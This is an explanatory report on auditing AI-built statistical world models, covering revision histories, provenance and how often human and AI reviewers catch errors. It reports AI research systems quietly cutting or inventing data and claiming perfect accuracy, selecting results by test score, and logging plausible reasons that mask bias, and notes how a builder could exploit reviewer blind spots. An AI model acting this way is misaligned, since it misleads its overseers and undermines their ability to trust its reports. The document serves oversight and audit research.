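| Activity: selection | Kept barriers with similar wiring, which had 9,998 storms and no shared failures. Left out four barriers as too different, with 400 storms and two shared failures. |
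| Activity: calculation | Added the 9,998 storms to `Beta(1, 1)` at full weight, before the builder opened this barrier's log. |
| Agents | A language model, with its exact version, selected the barriers and did the calculation. A named pump engineer approved the selection. |

The selection entry deserves the most attention. Including the four barriers that the language model left out would raise the posterior average to 3/10,500, or about 0.0003. This alone would not break the limit, but both failures in the register happened at omitted barriers, and the engineer should be able to explain why the model omitted them.

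PROV also records which entities derive from which others. Software can follow the prior and the likelihood back to their sources and warn if both lead to the same dataset. It can't do this for data a language model learned from in training, because nobody has a record of that step.

For an expert's prior, the agents should include the facilitator who asked the questions and the analyst who formed the distribution. *Eliciting Informative Priors by Modelling Expert Decision Making* (2023) distinguishes these two roles. For a language model's suggestion, the record should contain the full prompt and every reply, including those the builder didn't use. Zou and Liu published all their prompts and replies. Distribird can save every prompt and reply, but only if the user turns this on.

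### Simulating storms from the prior

A prior predictive check shows what a prior implies by simulating data from the model before it is fitted to any real data. According to *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025), the purpose is to see whether the model's behavior agrees with expert knowledge. *PriorWeaver* (2025), which presents a tool for building priors, gives predictions of negative incomes as an example of a problem the check can reveal.

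For the barrier, the software draws a value of *c* from the prior, simulates 100 storms, and repeats this many times. With `Beta(1, 1)`, every number of shared failures from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so about half of the simulated logs contain 50 or more. A pump engineer can reject this prior without knowing statistics. With `Beta(1, 9999)`, 99% of the simulated logs contain no shared failures, and the engineer would see nothing odd.

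The check can also compare the simulated logs with the real one. The usual approach, described in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025), is to calculate how often the prior would produce a result at least as extreme as the real one. A log without shared failures has a probability of about 1% under `Beta(1, 1)` and 99% under `Beta(1, 9999)`. The check therefore flags `Beta(1, 1)`, which makes the barrier look dangerous, but not `Beta(1, 9999)`, which makes it look safe. It would also accept `Beta(1, 299)`, which produces such a log 75% of the time but gives a posterior average of 0.0025, well above the limit.

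Some priors are too vague to simulate from. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (2026) discusses a model of yearly death rates whose prior does not reflect that far fewer than half of people die at 65. The paper suggests keeping the vague prior for fitting and simulating from a more informative one. An auditor would then have two priors to trace.

### Making the prior stronger or weaker

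Kallioinen and colleagues measure how much a conclusion depends on the prior by making the prior slightly stronger or weaker. They raise it to a power *α* close to 1, where values below 1 weaken it and values above 1 strengthen it. They call this power-scaling. A beta prior remains a beta prior:

`Beta(s, t)` becomes `Beta(αs − α + 1, αt − α + 1)`

With *α* = 0.5, `Beta(1, 9999)` becomes `Beta(1, 5000)`, and the posterior average doubles to about 0.0002. With *α* = 2, it halves. Scaling the likelihood in the same way is equivalent to counting the 100 storms as 50 or 200, and it changes the average by no more than 1%. The conclusion comes almost entirely from the prior, so the auditor should ask for the prior's source before examining the log. In a program with dozens of priors, this check is a quick way to find those that matter. The software can usually reuse its existing posterior samples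 instead of fitting the model again.

Power-scaling can miss ways that results depend on the prior. If `s` and `t` are both 1, the formula returns `Beta(1, 1)` for every *α*, so power-scaling detects no sensitivity to this prior, even though replacing it with `Beta(1, 9999)` makes the posterior average about 100 times smaller. Power-scaling also can't move the centre of a prior without changing its shape. Because it makes only small changes, it wouldn't show that the barrier fails its specification once *α* falls to about 0.1.

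Neither power-scaling nor a prior predictive check can show where a prior came from. `Beta(1, 9999)` gives the same results whether an engineer calculated it from 9,998 storms or a language model made it up.

Kallioinen and colleagues caution modellers not to keep adjusting their priors until the warnings disappear. An AI builder could try hundreds of priors this way within an hour, and the finished program would contain only the last one.

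## What does the revision history reveal?

The revision history shows how long a builder searched before it found a model that passed its checks. A model found after a long search deserves less trust than an identical one that passed on the first attempt, and the finished program doesn't show which happened.

### Twenty wrong models and one pass

Suppose a check compares a model's predictions with storms the builder set aside, and a wrong model has a 5% chance of passing. If the builder tries 20 wrong models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the builder then submits only a model that passed, the reader sees the pass but not the other 19 attempts.

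The number of attempts changes how strongly a pass supports a model. Suppose a correct model passes 95% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. After a single attempt, a pass is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely if the model is correct as if it is wrong. After 20 attempts, the probability that at least one model passes is 98% if one of the 20 is correct and 64% if none is, a ratio of only about 1.5. An auditor who knows about the other 19 attempts can ask for another check on new storms, which a wrong model that passed the first check has only a 5% chance of passing.

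Real variants are not independent. A language model usually edits its previous version, so the variants share most of their code and tend to pass or fail together, which makes the 64% too high. But the figure is too low if the builder sees each result and chooses its next change to do better on the check, as Dürr's AutoStan agent does.

### Choices made after seeing the log

A builder can mislead itself even if it fits only one model, a problem Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called the garden of forking paths. As Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) explain in *ForkSCOPE*, choosing a statistical test after seeing the data can invalidate the result even if the analyst runs no other test. For example, a builder might notice that the pumps failed mostly when the water was high, and add a separate failure rate for high water. If the failures had come mostly in winter, it would have added a rate for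 winter, and that model would have looked equally convincing. In either case, a list of versions would contain only one entry, so the history also has to record what the builder had seen before it made each choice.

Multiverse analysis, which can show which modelling decisions matter, also addresses this problem if the analyst reports the results of every defensible combination. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) describes the purpose as letting analysts put any one conclusion in context before they decide how much to trust it. Here are the flood probabilities for two choices in the barrier model:

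| Data | Prior `Beta(1, 99)` | Prior `Beta(2, 198)` |
|---|---|---|
| 200 runs, after removing 20 as unusual | 0.00022 | 0.00019 |
| All 220 runs | 0.00107 | 0.00075 |

Three of the four models meet the limit of 0.001. With the full log, the choice of prior determines whether the barrier meets the limit, though someone who saw only the upper row would conclude that the prior hardly matters. All four models leave out the shared power supply, because a multiverse analysis varies only the choices that somebody thought of.

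Competent analysts can reach widely different estimates. In a 2018 study that Balaji and colleagues cite, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players of colour. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference.

AI agents can now produce hundreds of such analyses cheaply. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) use these analyses to measure how unusual a reported result is. Among the analyses that pass a review for major errors, they find the share with results at or below the reported one and the share with results at or above it. The m-value is twice the smaller share. Suppose 200 independently built models of the barrier pass review, and four give a flood probability of 0.00022 or less. A reported probability of 0.00022 then has an m-value of 2 × 4/200 = 0.04.

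Miao and colleagues applied the method to results from human teams that had studied whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. The agents' analyses cost about $100 in total. They found that 13.5% of the teams' results had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had picked analyses at random. A low m-value is a reason to question a result, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong. A builder who had inspected the wiring might well get an unusual but correct answer, and if all 200 agents forgot the power supply, a wrong answer would look typical.

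Auditors may need to see the alternatives because people rarely think of them unprompted. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) gave 48 people with some statistical training two questions, including whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. For one question, each person saw only the AI-generated analysis with the highest or lowest result in a set of nine. For the other, they saw either three analyses or all nine. When people saw several analyses, they relied less on the extreme results, by 0.28 on a scale from 0 (ignoring a result) to 1 (adopting it completely). When asked what they would try next, only six people named a specific alternative variable or model.

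Showing nine analyses instead of three made little further difference, so an auditor may not need to study every discarded version. The study has two limitations here. The single analysis was always extreme, which makes anchoring on it especially harmful. The alternatives were sound analyses specified by experts, whereas a real revision history contains many broken drafts.

### Undisclosed choices in AI-written papers

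Some direct evidence on the value of a history comes from *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), which examined two AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each takes a task description, runs experiments and writes a paper.

Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the systems could not have seen it in training. Each item is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". For example, the rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The systems had to develop a method for predicting the answers. The researchers looked for four faults:

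| Fault | Test | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | Offer 20 datasets of varying difficulty and ask for four | Took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs that chose any | Took 47% of its choices from the easiest group when it knew the best previous scores, and 18% when it did not |
| Training on test data | Flip 20% or 30% of the answers, so that honest accuracy can't go much above 80% or 70% | No evidence of this | No evidence of this |
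| Reporting only flattering measures | Offer two equally suitable measures and add errors that lower one of them more | Choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first | Often used measures of its own instead |
| Selecting by test score | Reverse the test scores of five candidate projects and see which one the system picks | Picked the project with the best training and validation scores in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% after | 82% before and 31.5% after |

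In the test for training on test data, Luo and colleagues also found something they had not set out to study, that the systems sometimes cut down or replaced the dataset they were given. When 20% of the answers are wrong, even a method that knows the hidden rule scores only about 80%, yet The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in two such runs. In five of its 20 runs, it had used only part of the dataset or made up a new one, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper mentioned it. According to the log of one of these runs, it invented data to speed up training or prototyping.

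The last row of the table describes the same problem as the 20 variants, but here it is built into the software. Both systems score several candidate projects with access to the test results, then continue with the highest-scoring one. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 selected the project with the worst training and validation scores in 49% of trials, up from none before it.

Luo and colleagues then measured whether logs and code make such faults easier to find. Their auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than a person. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault. It was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The added material raised the share of faulty projects it caught from 47% to 78% and lowered the share of sound projects it wrongly flagged from 44% to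 30%. Even with the logs and code, fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct if only one project in ten had the fault.

The improvement is large, but the test was in some ways easier than a real audit. The auditor's instructions specified which fault to look for. Some faults were rare, so the researchers planted them by editing the code and changed the logs to match. They also supplied logs and code together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the logs contributed.

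### An invented history of the barrier model

A useful history records each change, what triggered it, the scores before and after, and the branches the builder rejected. In the example below, the score is the average log probability the model assigns to 50 hidden pump runs, one of which failed. A higher score is better.

| Version | Change | Trigger | Score | Flood probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
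| 1 | Learn the failure rate from all 220 runs | First attempt | −0.100 | 0.00107 | Replaced by version 2 |
| 2 | Remove 20 runs, which include six failures | The verifier found no proof for version 1 | −0.100 before and after | From 0.00107 to 0.00022 | Kept |
| 3 | Add a shared power supply that fails in one storm out of 200 | An engineer asked about the wiring | −0.100 before and after | From 0.00022 to 0.0051 | Rejected because the score did not improve |

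The submitted code for version 2 doesn't show whether anyone thought about power, but the revision history shows that an engineer raised the question and the builder dropped it because the score didn't improve. That was a bad reason, since the score covers only single pump runs and could not have improved even if the pumps did share a supply. The history also shows that the builder removed the 20 runs only after the proof had failed.

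In a history with hundreds of entries, an auditor could start with changes like these two, which move the flood probability across the limit without changing the predictive score. If the history recorded only that score, the auditor would have no reason to look at them.

A written summary at the end of a project is a poor substitute for the revision history. Balaji and colleagues examined 204 AI analyses and 19 human ones of the football data. Using only the reports, their software, ForkSCOPE, could recover about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53% of those in the human analyses. Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the text. ForkSCOPE therefore links each decision to the lines of code that carry it out. It also helps a reviewer decide where to begin, because it found just 17 decisions that at least a quarter of the analyses faced and on which they clearly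 split.

### A search that keeps several models

Many automated builders work on one model at a time and keep the best. Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, present a method called ModelSMC that keeps a population of candidate models, each with a weight. The candidates are simulation programs. Each round has three steps:

1. **Resample.** If a few candidates hold most of the weight, the software makes copies of them and drops candidates with little weight.
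2. **Propose.** The software keeps some candidates unchanged. For each of the others, a language model writes a revised program after reading the candidate, its recent ancestors and written feedback on how they performed.
3. **Weight.** The software weights each candidate by the probability it gives to the observed data, averaged over the possible values of its unknown parameters.

The barrier program with independent pumps and the one with a shared supply would form a small population of this kind, and the record of 100 storms would give them weights of 0.71 and 0.29. A search that kept only the best program would report a flood probability of 0.0001, whereas the weighted average of the two is 0.0015, which is above the limit.

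An auditor could use the weights to see which rival explanations remain plausible, and the ancestry and feedback to see how each program came about. In an example from neuroscience, Wahl and colleagues asked ModelSMC to improve a standard model of a neuron by adding ion channels. Ten runs produced 1,445 candidates, which they sorted by type of channel with a language model's help. When they compared the weights, a slow potassium current ranked first in nine of the ten runs. An auditor can check a conclusion like this without reading all 1,445 programs.

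On all three tasks measured, a version of ModelSMC with only one candidate had a better median fit than the version that keeps a population. For an auditor, the main benefit of a population is the record of alternatives, which is incomplete unless the software saves the candidates it drops. In a population of ten, a candidate with 1% of the weight survives resampling about one time in ten.

The weights also compare only programs that the language model wrote. In a test on a kidney model, candidates with a different kind of mechanism received almost no weight, and the researchers concluded that the data had ruled out broad classes of hypotheses. The language model may also never have written a good version of a rival mechanism. Wahl and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the language model to propose the right structure, and that the weights rely on approximate likelihoods.

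### ARIA's plans for version control

Programmers track revisions with version control software, which stores each saved version of a file along with who changed it and when. ARIA wants a similar system for world models. In the first Safeguarded AI thesis, this system holds both world models and safety specifications, and humans review changes to them, which are submitted as patches (sets of edits to an existing version). ARIA also funded research on the underlying mathematics, including how to represent incremental updates to a world model.

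People can realistically review every patch when AI assistants suggest a few changes a day. If a group of agents produced 1,000 patches a day, reviewing them at five minutes each would take 83 hours. In the second thesis, Ammann describes many agents working in parallel, each on its own copy of the model, and calls for a system that preserves "branches, dead ends, and successful paths" as provenance. Version 3 of the barrier model would be one of those dead ends, and an auditor could find it years later. Ammann also wants people to be able to inspect where particular changes came from, but the thesis no longer calls for human review of every patch.

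Ammann would store models as structured objects instead of text, so the software can check the result when two branches merge. Suppose one agent adds a shared power supply and lowers each pump's own failure probability so the total stays at 0.01. Another agent adds debris as a cause of failure and makes a similar adjustment elsewhere in the program. Ordinary version control might combine the edits without reporting a conflict because they affect different lines, even if the total is now wrong. In Ammann's design, the software would report that the merged model violates the constraint on the total. These are goals for software the programme is funding, so there is no evidence yet on how well auditors can use it.

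### Missing and altered entries

A builder that writes its own history can leave out an attempt, so it is safer for the software that runs the builder to record every program the builder executes and every file it opens. The auditor can then compare the number of entries with an independent figure, such as the bill for computing time. The record will still lack ideas that the builder considers and drops without writing code, unless it also includes the builder's written reasoning.

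Even a complete history of one run can mislead. A company could start the builder from scratch 20 times and hand over only the history of the one run that passed. The auditor, like the reader who sees only the survivor of 20 models, wouldn't know about the 19 failures. One solution is for the company to register each run with an outside body before starting it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

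Ordinary logs are also easy to change, and Luo and colleagues changed logs when they planted faults. Hashes, which are short codes calculated from files, make such changes detectable because changing even one character almost certainly gives a different code. If each entry in the history includes the hash of the entry before it, nobody can delete version 3 without changing every later hash. Someone outside the company has to hold a copy of the latest hash, because otherwise the company could recalculate them all without being noticed.

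When the person in charge approves a stage, ForkSCOPE writes a lock file with the hashes of what they approved. It also stores each of the language model's answers under a hash of the prompt, the model and the input, so that others can check which prompts produced the results. Ammann points out that an organisation that receives a proof from someone else needs good reason to trust that it concerns the right system. For a world model, a hash could tie a proof to the exact version it covers. A hash can't show that an entry was true when the builder wrote it.

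### Stated reasons and real causes

The reason a builder logs for a change may be sensible without being the real cause. Miao and colleagues' experiment shows this because they knew what made their agents differ. All the agents for a given question had the same data, language model and instruction to be rigorous, and differed only in a short paragraph that gave each agent a belief, for example for or against immigration. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds, logged a rationale for each, and chose one to report. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration increases support for the welfare state, and those with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report the opposite.

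The logged reasons sounded purely methodological. An anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent found almost the same negative association in a simple model. The first treated it as a consistent finding. The second wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to adjust for differences between countries. This is a standard concern, so a reviewer who read only that entry would probably approve. Most of the final analyses also passed review. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they judged.

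The bias is easier to see across many entries. On average, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged over the next nine. Each group also used the choices that favoured its own belief more often. An auditor of the barrier model could similarly check whether the builder investigated unusual pump runs only when they raised the flood probability.

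A more direct test is to rerun the builder with one thing changed. This requires the exact original instructions, data and reward. It also requires the same language model, because different models can reach systematically different but defensible conclusions from identical data, according to *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026). Suppose the builder wrote in its log that a faulty switch caused the six failures in the removed runs. The auditor could give the builder the same 220 runs several times, but with a flood limit of 0.01 instead of 0.001. If the builder now usually keeps all 220, it probably removed the 20 runs to meet the limit.

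## How often do human and AI reviewers find the errors?

People and AI systems both miss many errors that are open to inspection. In experiments, people working alone found between a fifth and two-thirds of the errors in code and spreadsheets. AI reviewers ranged from finding almost none to finding nearly all, and many also flagged sound work. Assessing a reviewer therefore requires both recall, the share of real errors that the reviewer flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags.

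### Errors in spreadsheets

Much of the evidence on human inspectors comes from spreadsheets, which, like probabilistic programs, are models made of short formulas. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews nine experiments in which more than 1,000 people in total looked for errors in spreadsheets. On average, they found 60% of the errors. People working alone to inspect software found only 20% to 40%.

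These are averages, and detection rates vary widely between errors. In one experiment that Panko describes, experienced developers inspected a spreadsheet with 14 errors. Fewer than 60% of them caught even the simplest error, over 90% missed the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. Panko adds that inspectors rarely notice omissions, especially when the author has misunderstood the situation. The missing power supply in the barrier model is an error of this kind.

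Groups find more errors than individuals. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes a 1999 experiment in which students found 63% of the errors alone and 83% in teams of three. If the students had missed errors independently of each other, teams of three would have found 1 − 0.37³, or about 95%. They found fewer because some errors are hard for everyone. Discussion seems to have added little. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) pooled the findings of every possible trio of students who had worked alone, and the average trio had corrected 81%.

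At these rates, even a page-long model may well contain errors after review. According to Panko, people building spreadsheets make an error in about 3.9% of cells. At that rate, a program with 20 formulas has a 55% chance of containing at least one error. Fixing the errors found by one person with 63% recall lowers that chance to 25%, and fixing those found by a team with 83% recall lowers it to 12%. An AI builder may make more or fewer errors than a person, and probably makes different ones, so these figures are only a rough guide.

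### Checking formulas

Formal specifications may be harder to check than spreadsheets. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some familiar with formal methods, to check logical formulas that restricted how one side could move in a game of capture the flag. A formula was sound if some plan could satisfy it and every such plan was guaranteed to win, and faulty otherwise.

The participants were right 45% of the time. Half the formulas were sound, so someone who approved every formula would have scored about 50%. Most of their errors came from approving formulas that allowed a loss, which is the worst mistake to make with a safety specification. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no clear difference. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher but were also particularly prone to overconfidence.

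Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that called such formulas interpretable or transparent to people. None of the papers had tested this claim on anyone except its own authors.

### A visible formula for apartment prices

An auditor can understand how a model works and still overlook its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, who predicted the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same predictions from the model, but only some people saw its formula.

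People who saw a formula with two inputs were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But in the first experiment, people who saw a formula were less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced two unusual apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers suspected the extra detail had distracted them. In a later experiment, a note saying these apartments were unusual essentially removed this disadvantage. People who saw the formula also did better in an experiment where they gave their own estimate before seeing the model.

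The participants were members of the public judging one prediction at a time, which is quite different from a pump engineer judging assumptions. Even so, the remedy takes little enough effort to be worth trying. Before opening the barrier program, the engineer could list everything that might stop both pumps, then look for each item in the code. An engineer who starts with the code is more likely to check only what is there.

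### Expert teams with and without ChatGPT

There appears to be no published trial in which experts audit world models written by AI. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest one, a randomised trial with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team received a published social science study with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce some results, find errors and propose further checks. A major error was one that could affect the study's claims, such as a wrongly defined variable.

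| Team | Major errors found, on average | Minor errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| People who could use ChatGPT | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| ChatGPT, with people passing on its instructions | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The last row is out of date because the trial took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and current models are far stronger. The second row is more worrying because those teams could read everything that the human-only teams could, yet found fewer than half as many major errors. They may have relied on ChatGPT too much, but the teams that used it most found no fewer errors than those that used it least, so the reason is unclear.

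### Faster writing and thinner review

All these inspectors had time to look for errors. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a paper on human error in spreadsheets, recommends inspecting no more than about 200 lines of code in a session of about two hours, because people who go faster find fewer errors. AI systems can write 200 lines in seconds, and there is now evidence of how this speed affects review.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes roughly tripled between early 2025 and April 2026, while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The company relied increasingly on AI reviewers:

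| Share of proposed changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three changes a month. Most of the extra load went into approvals without any comment.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. This suggests that ordinary faults did not become much more common, or that AI reviewers caught the extra ones. But developers reverse a change only when they notice a problem. If an AI builder removed the shared power supply from the barrier model and a busy reviewer approved the change, nothing would go wrong until the next power failure during a storm.

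AI reviewers also create work for people. *Level Up!*, a 2026 study of code review, found that 89% of developers check whether AI comments are valid when they review a change. The amount of work depends on how often the comments are wrong.

### Eight readings by an AI auditor

Dong measured how often an AI auditor failed to block faulty code and how often it blocked correct code. The code consisted of short Python functions written by a language model, all of which passed a set of visible tests. Dong counted a function as correct if it also passed a set of hidden tests, and as faulty otherwise. The auditor, a model from a different company, read each function's specification, code and visible tests before deciding whether to block it.

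A single reading caught 10.7% of the 110 faulty functions. Eight independent readings together caught 30.0%, but 16.0% of the correct functions were also blocked by at least one of the eight. The faults were difficult ones that had all survived the visible tests, so the auditor would catch a larger share of all the faults that a model makes. When each model read every function four times, the newer GPT-6 Astra caught 11.5 percentage points more of the faulty functions than the first model, at about the same false-positive rate.

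Adding more readings raised both the share of faulty functions caught and the share of correct ones blocked, to 48.2% and 36.0% with twenty readings by three families of models. In a single reading, the auditor flagged 10 of 56 faulty functions with the original instructions, and 25 with an extra sentence telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover.

Many of the remaining misses may be due to incomplete specifications rather than poor auditing. Models from three families missed 57 of the 110 faulty functions in every reading. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of these 57, the written specification did not say what the function should do in the case where it failed the hidden test. A reviewer of the barrier model would have the same difficulty if nobody had written down whether water in one street counts as a flood.

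The wording of the task greatly changed the results on scientific code. Dong used SciCode, a benchmark that divides research problems into steps, and asked the auditor to review the code for one step at a time. When the task began with the whole problem, the auditor flagged 87.7% of the faulty programs and 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes because a step did not solve the entire problem. When the task named the step, the auditor flagged 72.8% of the same faulty programs and 36.0% of the same correct ones. A request to review `pump_fails` should therefore make clear that the function covers one pump and isn't supposed to calculate the probability of a flood.

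Ordinary software was better than AI at some checks. In the test of research reports described earlier, tracing numbers to their sources caught every inconsistent report but none of the errors repeated throughout a report. The AI auditor caught most of the repeated errors, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. But it missed all 20 scientific data tables with duplicated rows and all 20 with a shuffled column. Rules written from the tables' documentation caught 92 of 140 faulty tables, the AI auditor caught 65, and together they caught 112.

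All of these faults were either accidental or planted by researchers. A builder trying to hide a fault could exploit the known weaknesses, for example by putting the same error in its code, logs and report.

### Differences between AI reviewers

Recall also depends heavily on the reviewer. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Given the same one-sentence request to review the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. With detailed instructions, Gemini's share rose to 37.3%. Two small models trained specifically to review papers found less than 3%. False-positive rates were below 10% for most systems, so high recall doesn't always require many false alarms.

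AI reviewers found more of the errors in two studies of scientific code. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a system in which one AI model reviews code that another has written. The developers planted defects in the code and tried several models as the reviewer. Depending on the model, the reviewer caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached it and rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 sound changes. The three models that caught the most defects also rejected the most sound changes. Dong reports that Chelate and Heuer found a similar pattern in *The replication trap* (2026), where AI reviewers caught nearly all the flaws planted in statistical scripts but flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts.

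### Sifting the flags

Such false-positive rates matter most when faults are rare. Let *p* be the share of items that are faulty, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a world model has 1,000 parts for review and ten of them are faulty, so *p* is 0.01. The table applies the measured rates to this case.

| Reviewer | Faults flagged | Sound parts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
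|---|---|---|---|
| Dong, general code, eight readings | 3 of 10 | 158 | 1.9% |
| Dong, scientific code, whole problem as the task | 9 of 10 | 680 | 1.3% |
| Dong, scientific code, one step as the task | 7 of 10 | 356 | 2.0% |
| Chelate and Heuer, lowest false-positive rate | 10 of 10 | 168 | 5.6% |
| Chelate and Heuer, highest false-positive rate | 10 of 10 | 495 | 2.0% |

A part picked at random has a 1% chance of being faulty, so most of these flags are only slightly better than a random choice. In the first row, a person who spends ten minutes on each flag needs 27 hours to check all 161. They find at most three faults, and seven remain in parts the reviewer did not flag.

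Reading only the flagged parts can still be a good use of time. Inspecting all 1,000 parts at ten minutes each would take 167 hours and, at the 60% recall of Panko's inspectors, would find six faults, or about 28 hours per fault. Someone who reads only the flagged parts would need nine hours per fault, provided they recognise every real fault among them. The flags speed up the search, but they are a poor basis for declaring the model sound.

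Some of the flags counted as false positives are real problems that the researchers had not planted, so the calculation is too pessimistic in this respect. In Dong's study of research reports, the auditor flagged 12 of the 74 reports that were supposed to be clean, and eight of those flags were for real defects. Most of the objections to sound changes in the astrophysics system were also about real weaknesses. A person reviewing the flags would want to know about these problems, even if few of them affect the probability of a flood.

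Reviewing parts that are more likely to be faulty would make a larger share of flags correct. If one part in five were faulty, 32% of the flags from the reviewer in the first row would be correct. Reducing false positives would also help. With a recall of 72.8% and one faulty part in 100, half the flags would be correct if the false-positive rate were about 0.7%. The automatic checks in Dong's studies of reports and data flagged no clean items, so it makes sense to run checks like these first and fix what they find.

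### Gaps that builder and reviewer share

A second reviewer is most useful if it notices errors the first one misses. Suppose an AI builder forgets the power supply in 30% of its attempts, and an AI reviewer overlooks a missing power supply 30% of the time. If the two lapses are independent, the omission survives in 9% of attempts. But if the reviewer has exactly the same gap in its knowledge as the builder, the omission survives in 30%, the same as with no review.

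Similar models do miss some of the same errors. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, planted a bug in each of several small functions and asked AI systems to review them. Claude found every textbook bug, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in all its attempts. Results were much more mixed for bugs that broke a professional convention. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Claude and OpenAI's Codex missed this every time, and Claude even described the swapped figures as the official ones. Google's Gemini caught it every time, so a reviewer from another company would have helped. But all four systems in the test missed a bug involving a hospital coding rule in all 20 attempts.

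Zietsman used only five functions in each experiment and chose them to expose this problem, so the results can't show how common it is. They do suggest that it is more likely when finding an error requires obscure knowledge. The wiring of a particular pump house is even more obscure than a hospital coding rule, and no choice of model will help if the wiring diagram was never published.

In a larger study, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers, mostly from *Nature Communications*. They judged 60.0% of the criticisms from GPT-5.2, the best AI reviewer, to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the issues that AI reviewers raised were ones that no human had mentioned.

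The AI reviewers repeated each other more than the human reviewers did. On average, two AI reviewers shared 21% of their criticisms, even though the three AI models came from different companies, while two human reviewers shared only 3%. For an important world model, one AI reviewer and one engineer are therefore likely to find a wider range of problems than two AI reviewers.

Dong's system does not let a model review work by a model from the same company. On scientific code, the model that had written the programs caught a share of the faults 46.9 percentage points lower than the outside auditor did. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of independence, because the outside auditor was a different model with different settings, and it also flagged more of the correct programs.

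### Help with double-checking

A reviewer can make up for a gap in its knowledge by looking things up or running code. On the astrophysics papers, Zubeldia and colleagues' system, which has to retrieve and read the cited papers, found 46.7% of the errors in citations, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Their system had no advantage on machine learning papers, probably because the other models already knew that literature. Claude Code, which could write and run small programs, found 91.1% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers. An AI reviewer of the barrier model should also have the wiring diagram, the maintenance records, and permission to run the program.

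Other tools are meant to help the human reviewer. *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) gives that name to any tool that helps people double-check an AI system's output. One example sends a language model the same question several times and shows the user the sentences on which its answers disagree. For a world model, such a tool could generate ten versions of the barrier program and highlight the lines that differ. If one version includes a power supply, the engineer will probably think to ask about it, but if all ten omit it, their agreement may be falsely reassuring.

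Gordon and colleagues point out that people who know how a coworker thinks can guess where that person's mistakes are likely, but an AI system's mistakes don't follow human patterns. They also expect that tools for checking AI work will have to suit the user's expertise, since a pump engineer and a statistician need to see different things. The results with ChatGPT in 2024 are a reason to test any such tool by comparing people who use it with people who don't.

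Auditors can also test the people who approve the model. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that review comments per line of code had fallen in leading open-source AI projects as output grew. They propose that independent auditors select pieces of work and require the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If nobody on the team could explain an important part, any release that depends on it would have to wait.

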